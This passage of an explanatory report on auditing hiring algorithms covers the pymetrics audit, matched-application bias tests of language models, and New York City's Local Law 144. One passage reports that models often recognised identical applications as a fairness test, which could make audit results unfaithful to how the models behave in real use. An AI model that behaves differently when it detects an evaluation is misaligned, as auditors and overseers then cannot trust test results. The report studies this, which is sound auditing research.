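The auditors also left out the company's other products, versions customised for particular clients, and a new set of numerical and logical games. More importantly, they did not investigate whether the twelve games measure ability or predict job performance. Wilson told HR Brew (*What does an “audit” for bias in automated hiring tech really mean?*, 2022) that he did not feel entirely qualified to judge this because he is not a cognitive scientist. pymetrics showed the auditors a confidential presentation on the subject, and the auditors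 urged the company to publish the results.

A lottery would also pass the four-fifths rule in a large enough sample, since it selects every group at about the same rate. pymetrics did require its models to predict well, but it judged them by how well they distinguished the employer's chosen staff from other players. The model that the auditors studied most closely would rank a random member of the chosen staff above a random other player 72% of the time. That does not show that high scorers will do the job better once hired. Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2022), in *A Silicon Valley love triangle*, argue that an audit of a hiring tool should examine the assumptions behind it, and they trace the one behind pymetrics' product to the eugenicist idea that ability is innate and that tests can reveal it. That history doesn't settle whether pymetrics' games predict anything, which has to be tested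 empirically. The answer also matters legally, because an employer whose tool has a disparate impact has to show that the tool is job-related.

### Why a pass on the bias set may not carry over to applicants

The audit provides fairly strong evidence that, under its standard process in mid-2020, pymetrics tested models as its documents described, and that a model that went through the process satisfied the four-fifths rule on the bias set. The audit does not show that the same model would satisfy the rule among the people who later apply for the job.

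Suppose a model passes 60% of people who play cautiously and 20% of everyone else. In the bias set, half the men and half the women play cautiously, so both groups pass at 40% and the ratio is 1. The employer then advertises a job, and 70% of the men who apply but only 40% of the women are cautious players. Now the pass rates are

$$\text{men: } 0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.48, \qquad \text{women: } 0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.36$$

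and the ratio is 0.75. The model has not changed, the code has no bug, and the tool now fails the rule.

Wilson and colleagues raised this problem and said they could not directly audit how representative the bias set was. It includes only people who answered an optional survey about their sex and race and had played the games for earlier clients. pymetrics gave them some reassurance on both points. It reported that over 75% of players answered the survey, and its own study of about 40,000 applicants to four employers found essentially no link between demographics and willingness to answer. Players came from 191 countries, with about 40% of players from the United States, and the company had built models for jobs in 16 of the 23 major groups in a US government classification of occupations. But a pool that is diverse overall can still differ greatly from the applicants for one job in one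 city.

pymetrics kept the bias set out of training but used it to choose among candidate models, which is another reason to expect somewhat worse results in use. Suppose the set has 2,000 people in each racial group, 30% of the most successful group pass, and a model's true ratio for another group is 0.76. The model would still reach 0.8 on the bias set by luck about one time in six. A search that tries many models and keeps those that reach 0.8 will tend to keep some of the lucky ones. Testing the chosen models on players the search had never used would have caught many of them.

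The company's main answer was to test again after release. In a white paper for customers, pymetrics (2023) acknowledges that the applicant pool can greatly affect the results and says it frequently checks its models on real applicants. Wilson and colleagues considered this reasonable because pymetrics said it would withdraw and replace any model that failed, but they did not audit these checks. The contract's work plan had included a walk-through of the review that pymetrics normally did after a model had been live for 12 months, and bias testing on five sets of real candidate data. The final report lists the annual re-testing as out of scope and describes a full dataset for only one model. The first published measurements of the tool's effect on real applicants at scale came in 2026, in a study of four million pymetrics decisions.

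### The dispute over cooperative audits

The auditors called their method a cooperative audit because the company gave them, as outsiders, privileged access to its code and documents. In *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* (Brookings, 2021), the data scientist Alex Engler warns that an auditor's financial dependence on a client can undermine the public value of an audit. His main example of misuse was the audit of pymetrics' competitor HireVue, in which the auditors had examined only the documents for one assessment. The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) reported that critics accused HireVue of using that audit as a publicity stunt. Engler thought the pymetrics audit was much more thorough, but he noted that the auditors had not disclosed specific bias statistics for finished models. They did publish a graph of the ratio for one finished model.

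A thorough audit can still lead to exaggerated claims. In TechTarget's *Why algorithmic auditing can't fully cope with AI bias in hiring*, Polli said that an algorithm that met the four-fifths rule was "basically free of bias" and that the whole pymetrics platform had undergone the audit. The first claim goes well beyond the rule, which Polli had described to Fortune (2019) as a "minimum standard". The second contradicts the auditors' list of exclusions. The audit contract also let pymetrics use the university's name and logo in a press release about the audit's existence and purpose.

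Other critics object to cooperation itself. According to TechTarget, Sloane says audits are open to interference by vendors, on whom the auditors depend for money. She has also written that the cooperative approach considers only whether a tool works as intended and ignores issues such as the diversity of its developers. Geiger, Tandon and colleagues (2024), in *Making Algorithms Public*, ask whether people can trust audits that the audited company has funded, helped to scope and co-authored. Ryan Carrier, who runs the auditor-training organisation ForHumanity, told HR Brew that such work is "a consulting gig" as long as auditors have no independent standards or certification and report to the company.

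Wilson and colleagues reply that if only unpaid audits counted as objective, few people could afford to do them, and graduate students would end up working for nothing. They also point out that they were paid before the findings, that they kept their tests secret and that the contract was published. Polli added that the auditors needed the company's cooperation only to get access to its code.

These safeguards address fairly well the concern that pymetrics bought a favourable verdict, but they do much less to address how the audit's question was chosen, because pymetrics and the auditors agreed on the scope before the auditors saw any code. The auditors rightly argue that a fixed benchmark makes a clear result possible, but pymetrics had chosen a benchmark that its software was already designed to meet.

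Co-authorship may have slightly affected what readers learned. The auditors wrote in their own report that filling gaps with decision trees produced the fairest model overall, though it recognised fewer of the employer's strong performers (68%, against 75% for the original). The conference paper they wrote with pymetrics says that they could not find an alternative that outperformed the original "in terms of fairness or predictive performance". It omits the results for brevity, so someone who read only the paper would not learn that a fairer model existed. The authors may have meant only that no model was better on both measures, and a footnote says that pymetrics did not materially write or alter the results.

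## Testing language models with matched job applications

An outside auditor who cannot read a hiring tool's code may be able to send it matched applications under different names, as social scientists do with employers. Researchers have tested many large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, this way. An employer can ask such a model to rate a job application without first training it on past hiring decisions.

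### From human employers to language models

Social scientists call an audit study that uses fictitious job applications a correspondence study. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published one from Boston and Chicago, in which résumés with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports the gap in that study as about 3.2 percentage points.

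Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US firms. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports that distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. Gao and colleagues cite a gap of 1.6 points from the same experiment, adjusted for employer and occupation.

A language model is easier to test than an employer. An employer who receives the same résumé under two names may notice, so researchers have to vary the applications and compare averages. A model that keeps no memory between requests can't notice the repetition, so researchers can have it rate one application under a hundred names. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that openly testing a company's recruiters would require gathering everyone involved in hiring and giving them a set of applications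 to judge. The recruiters could also hide their real preferences.

### How a matched-pair test works

The auditor first chooses the population of applications that the result should describe. A random sample of one employer's applications can support a conclusion about that employer's applicants, while a dozen invented profiles may support a conclusion only about those profiles. The way the auditor finds test cases also affects what the audit can show. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, had a model write everyday scenarios, and often had it try again when simulated people from different groups made similar choices. They found 506 scenarios in which the groups' choices differed significantly. They acknowledge that a search like this finds examples of bias but cannot show how common it is.

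Next, the auditor alters the attribute, usually through the name, title and pronouns, and checks that the model detects the signal. When Keita and colleagues checked this, four models identified the Black, Asian, Hispanic and Arab versions of a résumé almost every time, but identified the White versions only 8% of the time and otherwise mostly answered that they could not tell. Comparing the Black and White versions therefore partly meant comparing a clear signal with no signal.

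Matched applications must be identical except for the applicant's name, which is easy to get wrong. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) reworded their instructions to the model to see whether the results would change. Applicants with Black names then seemed to do worse, but the two groups of names had been attached to different applications. When they compared matching applications, the apparent penalty fell from 0.32 to 0.01.

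The auditor then repeats the test to average out random variation, since a model may answer the same request differently each time. Repetition does not correct for using too few names, because the result may reflect something peculiar to those names. Vohra and Ravikiran used five full names for each combination of race and sex, while Keita and colleagues used at least 670.

Finally, the auditor compares the results and reports the uncertainty. An auditor who makes 36 comparisons at the usual 5% significance level should expect about two false alarms even if names have no effect, so the threshold has to be stricter when there are many comparisons.

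### Why only the discordant pairs count

Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 pairs of applications to a tool that advances or rejects each one. Version A has a man's name and version B has a woman's.

| | Version B advanced | Version B rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Version A advanced | 500 | 40 |
| Version A rejected | 20 | 440 |

The tool advances version A in 540 pairs and version B in 520, a gap of 2 percentage points. Both versions get the same result in 940 pairs, so the name usually makes no difference. Only the 60 discordant pairs, in which the tool advances just one version, show which name it favours when the name does make a difference.

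If the tool favoured neither name, each discordant pair would be like a coin toss, and about 30 would go each way. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from an even one. With $b$ pairs favouring A and $c$ favouring B,

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}} = \frac{40-20}{\sqrt{60}} \approx 2.6$$

A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in a hundred. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0.5 to 3.5 points.

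The two-proportion z-test treats the two versions as unrelated groups of 1,000 people and would give a $z$ of only 0.9. It would miss the gap because its noise estimate includes the large differences between strong and weak applications, which cancel out in a matched pair.

An auditor also has to consider the size of the gap relative to the overall selection rate. Gao and colleagues found that in 24,024 pairs, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, advanced only the White-named candidate 953 times and only the Black-named one 443 times. They describe the resulting gap of 2.12 percentage points as larger than the 1.6-point gap among human employers. But GPT-3.5 advanced 91% of candidates, so the impact ratio was about 0.98. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's study, where few applicants of either race got a callback, a 3.2-point gap meant a ratio of about 0.67.

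### A 2024 test on real teaching applications

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) used a public records request to obtain 1,373 applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district. They kept the 801 that included both a résumé and a video interview. They gave each model the job requirements, the résumé and a transcript of the interview, and asked for a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5. As far as they knew, the district did not use such software.

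They first computed impact ratios for GPT-3.5 on the original applications. When only a score of 5 counted as success, Black and Hispanic applicants did better than White applicants. When a 4 was enough, White applicants did better, and when a 3 was enough, the groups were nearly equal. The estimates were imprecise, and even precise estimates could not have shown whether differences between the groups came from bias in the model or from different qualifications.

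To separate these explanations, the researchers made eight versions of every application, one for each combination of two sexes and four racial or ethnic groups. They changed names, titles and pronouns, and removed details that might contradict the new identity, such as a mention of a husband. They replaced each applicant's college with one chosen at random from three large Texas universities, because a historically Black college or a women's college would have indicated the applicant's race or sex.

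The researchers tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, all long since superseded. The models generally scored women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than White ones. The racial differences were smaller for Mistral's models. The pattern in GPT-3.5 persisted when they reworded the prompt, left out the interviews, told the model to follow anti-discrimination guidance, or replaced the district with a mostly White one in West Virginia.

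### Why tests of newer models disagree

Gao and colleagues tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. For each of about 6,000 real US job advertisements, they created four pairs of candidates who were identical except for a distinctively Black or White name, and asked each model to decide in one word whether to hold a phone interview. GPT-3.5 was the only model that significantly favoured White names. Of the other 13, nine favoured Black names by 0.37 to 3.01 points, though two of those results were no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The remaining four, including GPT-5.4-mini, showed no significant gap. Most of the newer models also favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

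Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training methods reversed an earlier bias. This is plausible, but their evidence for the earlier bias comes from one model, GPT-3.5, which Gaebler and colleagues found favoured women and minority applicants for teaching jobs. The two teams may have used different versions of GPT-3.5, and they gave it different tasks, so the change cannot be attributed to the model's age alone.

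Vohra and Ravikiran found much less. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, which were recent at publication in September 2026. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. In yes-or-no decisions the average racial gap was 0.2 points, with a 95% interval within half a point of zero. One of the five models, Qwen3.5-397B, had favoured Black names by 1.04 points in Gao and colleagues' test. An average over five models could easily hide a gap of that size in one of them.

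When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four candidates, the order in which the candidates were listed affected the ranking at least as much as their names did. Candidates listed first gained about a tenth of a place in the ranking. An auditor who always listed the White-named applicant first could mistake this advantage for racial bias.

The prompt can matter even more. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found almost no gap between groups when they used simple prompts that warned against bias. They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name and a description of its culture. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points when the prompt included details about Meta. The gap disappeared when the models had to reason before answering, but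 came back when they were told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Across all the tests, gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black and female candidates.

Keita and colleagues found the opposite gender gap when they asked five mostly older models to estimate salaries. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, and the male versions received estimates about 1% to 3% higher on average. For GPT-4o-mini, acting as a recruiter, the difference was $899. Yet in Gao and colleagues' test, the same model advanced women 1.85 points more often than men. A model might recommend women more often and still predict lower pay for them, perhaps because women are actually paid less.

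The wording of the résumés explains part of the salary gap. Keita and colleagues used words such as "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female versions. They also ran a smaller test of 300 résumés with identical descriptions. Three of four models still estimated higher salaries for résumés with a male name, title and pronouns when told to act as a regular recruiter, but only one did when told to act as a senior expert.

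Some disagreements come from how researchers report their results. According to *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), women were 14.46% more likely to be hired than otherwise identical men, averaged across models. If that is a relative difference, it equals about 7 percentage points when half the men are hired, but less than 1 point when 5% are.

None of these tests examined a product that an employer was using. A vendor may build its tool on one of the same models, but with its own prompt, scoring scale and cut-off. Karvonen and Marks' results suggest that any of these could change a test's outcome.

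### Auditing as hypothesis testing

Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test, the standard statistical procedure for deciding whether evidence is strong enough to reject a starting assumption. They write the tool as a function $f$ and the requirement as a number $g(f)$, so that the tool complies if $g(f) \le 0$. If the law allowed a gap of up to one percentage point between men and women, for example, the requirement would be

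$$g(f) = |\text{selection rate for men} - \text{selection rate for women}| - 0.01$$

The auditor also needs evidence, a rule for turning it into a verdict, and a tolerance for error, such as a 5% chance of wrongly failing a compliant tool. The auditor has to make assumptions about how the evidence arose, for instance that the test applications resemble real ones.

The auditor's most important choice is whether to presume that the tool complies or that it doesn't. A tool presumed to comply passes unless the evidence against it is strong. Otherwise, the vendor has to prove that it complies. Cen and Alur compare this to the burden of proof in law.

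In the worked example, the estimated gap across 1,000 pairs was 2 points, with an interval from 0.5 to 3.5. The data are therefore reasonably compatible with a true gap on either side of one point. If the limit were one point, the tool would pass if the auditor presumed compliance and fail if the auditor presumed non-compliance.

The presumption also affects how much data a vendor will want to disclose. A vendor presumed compliant benefits from supplying as little as possible, because a small sample rarely proves anything, whereas a vendor that has to prove compliance needs a large sample. If 6% of pairs produced discordant results, the vendor would need at least about 1,600 pairs to show with 95% confidence that the gap was below one percentage point, even if its tool had no gap.

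Vohra and Ravikiran's first ranking test found no significant racial gap, but it was too imprecise to rule out a gap of 0.067 places, the largest that an earlier study of charitable aid had reported. After adding 12,000 more candidate placements, they could rule out a penalty that large in hiring, but not in lending or triage. They also planted artificial gaps in the triage data to test their method, which reliably detected large gaps but not ones as small as those in dispute.

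Cen and Alur apply the same reasoning to New York City's hiring-tool rules, which call for enough data to make an audit "statistically significant" but do not specify what the auditor should presume. If the auditor presumes that a tool is fair, and it is, more data will not produce a significant result except by chance. A test can reject that presumption, but failing to reject it does not prove that the tool is fair.

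### What a matched-pair test can miss

Keita and colleagues note that names convey education, income and citizenship as well as race, and Vohra and Ravikiran say that their test cannot separate race from social class. If a model rates an applicant with a distinctively Black name lower, the rating may partly reflect an association between that name and poverty. The model would still treat applicants with that name worse, but the auditor could not be sure why, or whether it would treat Black applicants with other names the same way.

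Names are only one of many signals of race in a job application. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from résumés and added membership of a college alumni network instead. Models favoured applicants linked to Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory. A test that changed only names would not have found this preference.

Invented applications may not resemble real ones. Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring results come from 12 profiles, and Keita and colleagues took their résumés from a public collection of examples from a résumé-building website. Some companies may soon generate the applications automatically. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (2026), Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, use language models to write matched résumés. This makes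 it easy to repeat a test whenever a vendor changes its tool. But they warn that a model asked to rewrite a résumé for a woman may also make her sound more or less qualified, which they try to prevent by writing a neutral résumé first and adding the personal details separately.

The most serious limitation is that a tool can pass every pair and still put a group at a disadvantage. Suppose a tool rejects everyone who has been out of work for more than a year and advances half of the other applicants. Changing the name on an application never changes the result. But if 30% of the women who apply have such a gap and only 10% of the men do, the selection rates are

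$$\text{women: } 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.35, \qquad \text{men: } 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$$

and the impact ratio is 0.78, below four-fifths. The auditor would need to ask whether the rule about employment gaps is job-related, which the matched pairs cannot show.

Gaebler and colleagues hid the names, pronouns and other obvious signs of identity in their teaching applications, and the impact ratios hardly changed. They could still predict applicants' race and sex quite accurately from the remaining text. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, also found that disparities persisted in public data on incomes and criminal records. Correcting the decisions that depended on race, sex or age reduced the disparity between groups but did not eliminate it, because factors that counted as merit were correlated with those traits. To measure the disparity among actual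 applicants, an auditor needs records of real decisions, like those in the 2026 study of four million pymetrics decisions.

### How much access an auditor needs

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors should not have to rely on inputs and outputs alone. Auditors can test only a small fraction of the possible inputs, so the result depends on which ones they think of. A developer that knows the test can correct the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying fault. If auditors find a problem, the outputs are little help in locating the cause.

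Casper and colleagues want auditors to have white-box access, which would let them examine and modify the model's internal workings. They also want auditors to see the training data, the documentation and the results of the developer's own tests, which they call "outside-the-box" access. To protect trade secrets, auditors could work at the developer's offices or run their analyses through a restricted connection.

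White-box access let Karvonen and Marks identify and neutralise patterns of internal activity associated with race and sex in models whose internals were public. This cut the hiring gaps between groups to below 2.5 points, and usually below one. It also reduced the effect of college affiliations, which is good evidence that the models had been using the colleges as a sign of race. The models' explanations would not have revealed this. In 63 cases where Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's apparent race or sex changed, its written reasoning never mentioned either.

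Cen and Alur consider black-box access the minimum for a meaningful audit and the best place to start, though they agree it is sometimes not enough. Two models trained on the same data or with the same procedure can behave differently, so an auditor cannot establish what the finished model does from the data or the procedure alone. A vendor can more easily dispute an inference from its code than a record of its tool giving two different answers to the same application. Output tests are also cheaper, and the auditor can reuse them after the vendor retrains the model. An earlier version of their paper, *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, adds that outsiders can run such tests even when the company offers little cooperation.

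This last advantage is smaller for hiring tools than for general-purpose chatbots. Anyone can open an account and test a chatbot, but a vendor may sell its hiring tool only to employers and refuse to let an auditor use it.

Cen and Alur also overstate the case when they say that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how an AI system would behave in practice. Vohra and Ravikiran gave models sets of job applications that were identical except for the names, and later asked what the request had been for. The question offered no options to choose from, yet in 89% of cases the models answered that it was a test of fairness or bias. They had also ranked all the candidates in these sets equally, so the test could not show how they would treat applicants who were not identical. But the models were just as likely to describe the request as a test when the candidates differed only in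 a hobby or neighbourhood, so the identical text may have prompted that answer. When the researchers hid the comparison among applications of varying quality, the models mentioned a fairness test only 2% of the time.

Casper and colleagues' argument is stronger for rare failures in open-ended systems, where an auditor may never think of the input that causes the harm. A hiring tool has a narrower task, and well-disguised matched applications can show whether names affect its decisions. The auditor may not need access to the model's internal workings for this test, but does need the vendor's actual prompt, settings and cut-off score, or access to the finished product that uses them.

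## How New York City defined its bias test in advance

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) describes the law as the first attempt to create an auditing regime for commercial machine-learning systems. Before anyone had carried out such an audit, the city had to decide what auditors should calculate, and its decisions limited what the audits could find.

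### What the law requires

*NYC Local Law 144* (New York City Council, 2021) applies to automated employment decision tools (AEDTs), which are programs that use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation. The law covers them only if an employer uses this output to "substantially assist or replace" its own judgement when screening people for jobs or promotions in the city. It excludes spreadsheets and junk email filters.

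Before using such a tool, the employer must publish a summary of the tool's latest audit online. It must also tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process, although the city's rules don't require the employer to offer one. These duties fall on employers and employment agencies, not on the vendor that built the tool.

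The hospital system NYU Langone objected that a ten-day wait would prolong staff shortages, according to the comments on *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, a web page of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law. NYU Langone had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in a year. But an employer can give notice on the careers section of its website before it advertises a job, which should avoid most of the delay.

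The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so using an unaudited tool for a year could cost just under $550,000, plus any fines for missing notices. By comparison, Cen and Alur list a maximum fine of 6% of worldwide annual turnover under the EU's Digital Services Act. DCWP began enforcement on 5 July 2023, six months after the law took effect. In January 2026, DLA Piper told employers to expect stricter enforcement (*Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026).

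The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool without breaking this law. DCWP's worked examples in the Rules of the City of New York's *§ 5-301 Bias Audit* include a hypothetical tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". In that example, 25% of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75% of Hispanic men, which gives a ratio of 0.33. The rule does not require the employer to explain or correct the gap.

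The law relies instead on publicity. Applicants might avoid an employer with poor figures, or a lawyer might use those figures in a discrimination claim, which the law does not prevent. In a letter to the mayor, a coalition of local civil rights and community groups argued that employers had little reason to object to a law that required only transparency, and suggested that those who objected had something to hide.

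### How the city narrowed the definition of a tool

The Council left the phrase "substantially assist or replace" undefined. In September 2022, DCWP's *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022) limited it to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to "overrule or modify" a conclusion based on other factors. A second draft that December dropped "or modify", and the final rule kept that change.

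If a tool's score and a recruiter's rating each make up half of a candidate's total, the law does not cover the tool, because its score does not outweigh the rating. An employer that gives the same tool 51% of the weight needs an audit.

DCWP's *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* (2023) contains objections from both sides. BABL AI, the auditing company behind the criterion audit, said that recruiters almost always see other information next to a tool's score, so employers could easily claim that the score was not the main factor. Sanford Heisler Sharp, a law firm that represents workers, expected employers to describe every decision as "holistic". The US Chamber of Commerce wanted the definition narrowed further, to cover only employers that relied solely on the output. The payroll company ADP had praised the first draft for leaving "supplemental uses"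 of machine learning out of the law.

Groves and colleagues analysed the 46 comments on the second draft. Thirteen came from civil society, including some of the paper's authors, and ten from companies that built hiring tools or ran employment platforms. Labour unions and other labour rights groups were poorly represented. Groves and colleagues also interviewed 17 experts and practitioners. Those who knew the drafting process said that vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition.

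This is credible, but the comments cannot explain most of the narrowing. DCWP's first draft already included the three situations, before the agency held a hearing on the rules, and DCWP later changed only two words in this part of the definition. Earlier lobbying could explain the rest of the narrowing.

DCWP rejected some of industry's requests. The first draft of the rule would have let one department of a company audit a tool that another department used, as long as the auditors had no part in using or developing it. The final rule bars anyone who works for, or has a financial interest in, the employer or the vendor from doing the audit. ADP and the Chamber asked DCWP to restore the original wording, and it refused. It also rejected the Chamber's proposal that employers publish "a statement on adverse impact" instead of the selection rates and impact ratios.

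Another definition covers only tools for which a computer at least partly chose the inputs and their relative importance. An employer could therefore write a rule by hand that rejects everyone who has been out of work for more than a year, and the rule would not need an audit, no matter how few women passed.

### What an auditor has to calculate

DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires impact ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The categories come from a report that US employers file with the federal government. DCWP's examples use two sexes, seven racial and ethnic groups, and the 14 combinations of these. Testing combinations can reveal that a tool disadvantages only Black women, for example, a kind of bias the pymetrics auditors had agreed not to look for. The Chamber objected that employers don't usually collect data on combinations,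 because applicants state their sex and race separately. The objection is weak because an employer that stores both answers for each person can combine them.

The required comparisons leave out age, disability and religion. A tool could reject nearly everyone over 50 and still have a ratio of 1.0 in every comparison. One practical reason for leaving some groups out is that employers seldom know which applicants belong to them. The Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, pointed out that people may not want to disclose a disability or their religion.

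If a tool selects people or sorts them into classes, the auditor compares selection rates. DCWP's example counts the women an employer chooses to interview "after use of an AEDT", so the rate may reflect a recruiter's decisions as well as the tool's output. If the tool scores people, the auditor compares scoring rates, the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample.

#### Historical, pooled and test data

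Auditors must normally use historical data from real use of the tool, and the data may come from several employers. An employer that has already used the tool can rely on a pooled audit only if it contributed its own records. ADP welcomed pooling because separate audits would burden small businesses. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that the rule did not specify what the auditor had to do with each employer's records.

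The objection matters because a large pool can hide one employer's results. Suppose one employer contributes data on 100 men and 100 women, and the tool selects 50 of the men and 30 of the women, a ratio of 0.6. The other employers contribute data on 9,900 men and 9,900 women, and the tool selects half of each. Across the pool, the tool selects 50% of men and 49.8% of women, a ratio of almost 1. The employer can publish this ratio even though the ratio for its own applicants is 0.6. The Center wanted auditors to use other employers' data only as far as necessary and to report each employer's own data separately. DCWP adopted neither proposal.

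An employer may use test data if it has too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit. The summary must explain why and describe how the test data was generated or obtained. The Institute for Workplace Equality, an employers' association, asked how much historical data was enough and whether simulated data was acceptable, but the final rule left both questions open. The rule also does not require test data to resemble the employer's applicants, so a balanced set of past players like the one pymetrics used would apparently qualify.

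The rule doesn't require the data to come from a particular period or place either. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, say that the mix of groups in some published audits made them doubt whether the data came from New York. They would require data from the past 12 months and from hiring relevant to the city. They work for Eticas.ai, a company that sells software for complying with the law.

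#### Small groups

An auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In DCWP's example of a tool that selects people for interview, the only ratio below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8 is 0.789, for Native American or Alaska Native women. They make up 17 of the 2,571 applicants, or 0.7%, so an auditor could leave that ratio out.

Galdon Clavell and González Sendino want the city to abolish this exemption because it can exclude the groups most at risk. But the tool selected 7 of the 17 women, and if it had selected one more woman, the women's ratio would have been about 0.90. A ratio this unstable is poor evidence of bias or of its absence. The auditor must justify the omission and publish the group's size and selection rate, so a reader can work out the missing ratio.

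Small groups cause another problem because the rule compares every group with whichever one did best. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that analysts traditionally choose the groups to compare before they see the data, and that choosing afterwards undermines the statistics. Suppose a fair tool scores 14 groups of 20 people, and each person has an even chance of scoring above the median. The best group's rate will typically be close to 70% by luck, so a group at 50% will have a ratio of about 0.7. The rule does not require confidence intervals or significance tests, which would help readers judge whether such a gap could be due to chance.

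#### Accuracy and job relevance

The required calculations do not test whether candidates who score higher do the job better. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino understand why the city chose the impact ratio, which an auditor can compute without knowing who was qualified. But they object that equal ratios don't show that a tool judges qualifications correctly. A tool that selected candidates by lottery could do well on this measure, as it could on pymetrics' own bias test.

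### From average scores to the median

Under the first draft, an auditor of a scoring tool would have divided each group's average score by the highest group average. This ratio depends on where the vendor's scale starts. If one group averages 80 and another 60, the ratio is 0.75. If the vendor adds 100 points to everyone's score, the averages become 180 and 160 and the ratio rises to 0.89, although the ranking of candidates hasn't changed.

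DCWP's second draft replaced each group's average score with the share of the group scoring above the overall median. Adding the same number of points to every score no longer affects the result, because the same people remain above the median. The change was an improvement, although one auditor told Groves and colleagues that it caused delays and extra work.

Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that both measures miss differences elsewhere in the distribution of scores. All four worked for Holistic AI, an AI governance company that had warned DCWP about this before the agency finished the rule.

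Suppose a tool scores 100 people from group A and 100 from group B, and 50 people in each group score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.0. But group A's scores are more spread out, so group A has more people at both the top and the bottom. The employer interviews the 20 highest scorers, 18 from group A and two from group B.

| Who gets an interview | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
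| Everyone above the median | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1.00 |
| The top 20 | 18 of 100 | 2 of 100 | 0.11 |
| Everyone except the bottom 20 | 82 of 100 | 98 of 100 | 0.84 |

At the employer's real cut-off, the ratio is 0.11, which is very unlikely to be due to chance ($z$ is about 3.8). Yet the published audit would show perfect equality. If the employer rejected only the bottom 20 and 18 of them came from group A, group A would be at a disadvantage instead.

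The problem can arise even with ordinary scores. Suppose two groups' scores form bell curves of equal width whose averages are a quarter of a standard deviation apart. About 55% of one group and 45% of the other score above the median, a ratio of 0.82, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. For the top 10% of candidates, the ratio is only 0.64. Employers with many applicants per job usually interview a small fraction of them, so using the median will often make a tool look fairer than it is in practice.

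Filippi and colleagues tested the idea on real data from a recruitment company, which had trained ten models to score candidates from 0 to 100, with a cut-off at 50. They compared the ratios at the median and at 50 for 77,460 candidates, once by sex and once by ethnicity for each model. The two gave the same result under the four-fifths rule in 16 of the 20 comparisons. In three, the median missed a group whose ratio was below 0.8 at the real cut-off, though one of these was nearly a tie (0.800 against 0.786). In the other, the median flagged a group that passed at the real cut-off. The ratio of average scores did worse, never falling below 0.84 in the four disputed cases.

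This is only moderate evidence that the median misleads in practice. But the company's cut-off was in the middle of its scale, where the two measures should differ least, so this test was unlikely to show a large difference.

Filippi and colleagues propose two alternatives that use every possible cut-off. If $r_g(p)$ is group $g$'s impact ratio when the employer rejects the lowest-scoring fraction $p$ of candidates, the first is the average ratio

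$$\int_0^1 r_g(p)\,dp$$

The second is the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. An auditor who knows roughly how many people the employer will reject can give the likely cut-offs more weight.

Averaging can also hide a problem. For one of the company's models, candidates of two or more races had a ratio of 0.75 at the real cut-off, but their ratio at the median was 0.85 and their average ratio was 0.83, both of which would pass. The second measure flagged them because their ratio reached 0.8 at only 65% of the possible cut-offs. Filippi and colleagues agree that testing the tool at the actual cut-off is better when the auditor knows it.

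### Fixed metrics or the auditor's judgement

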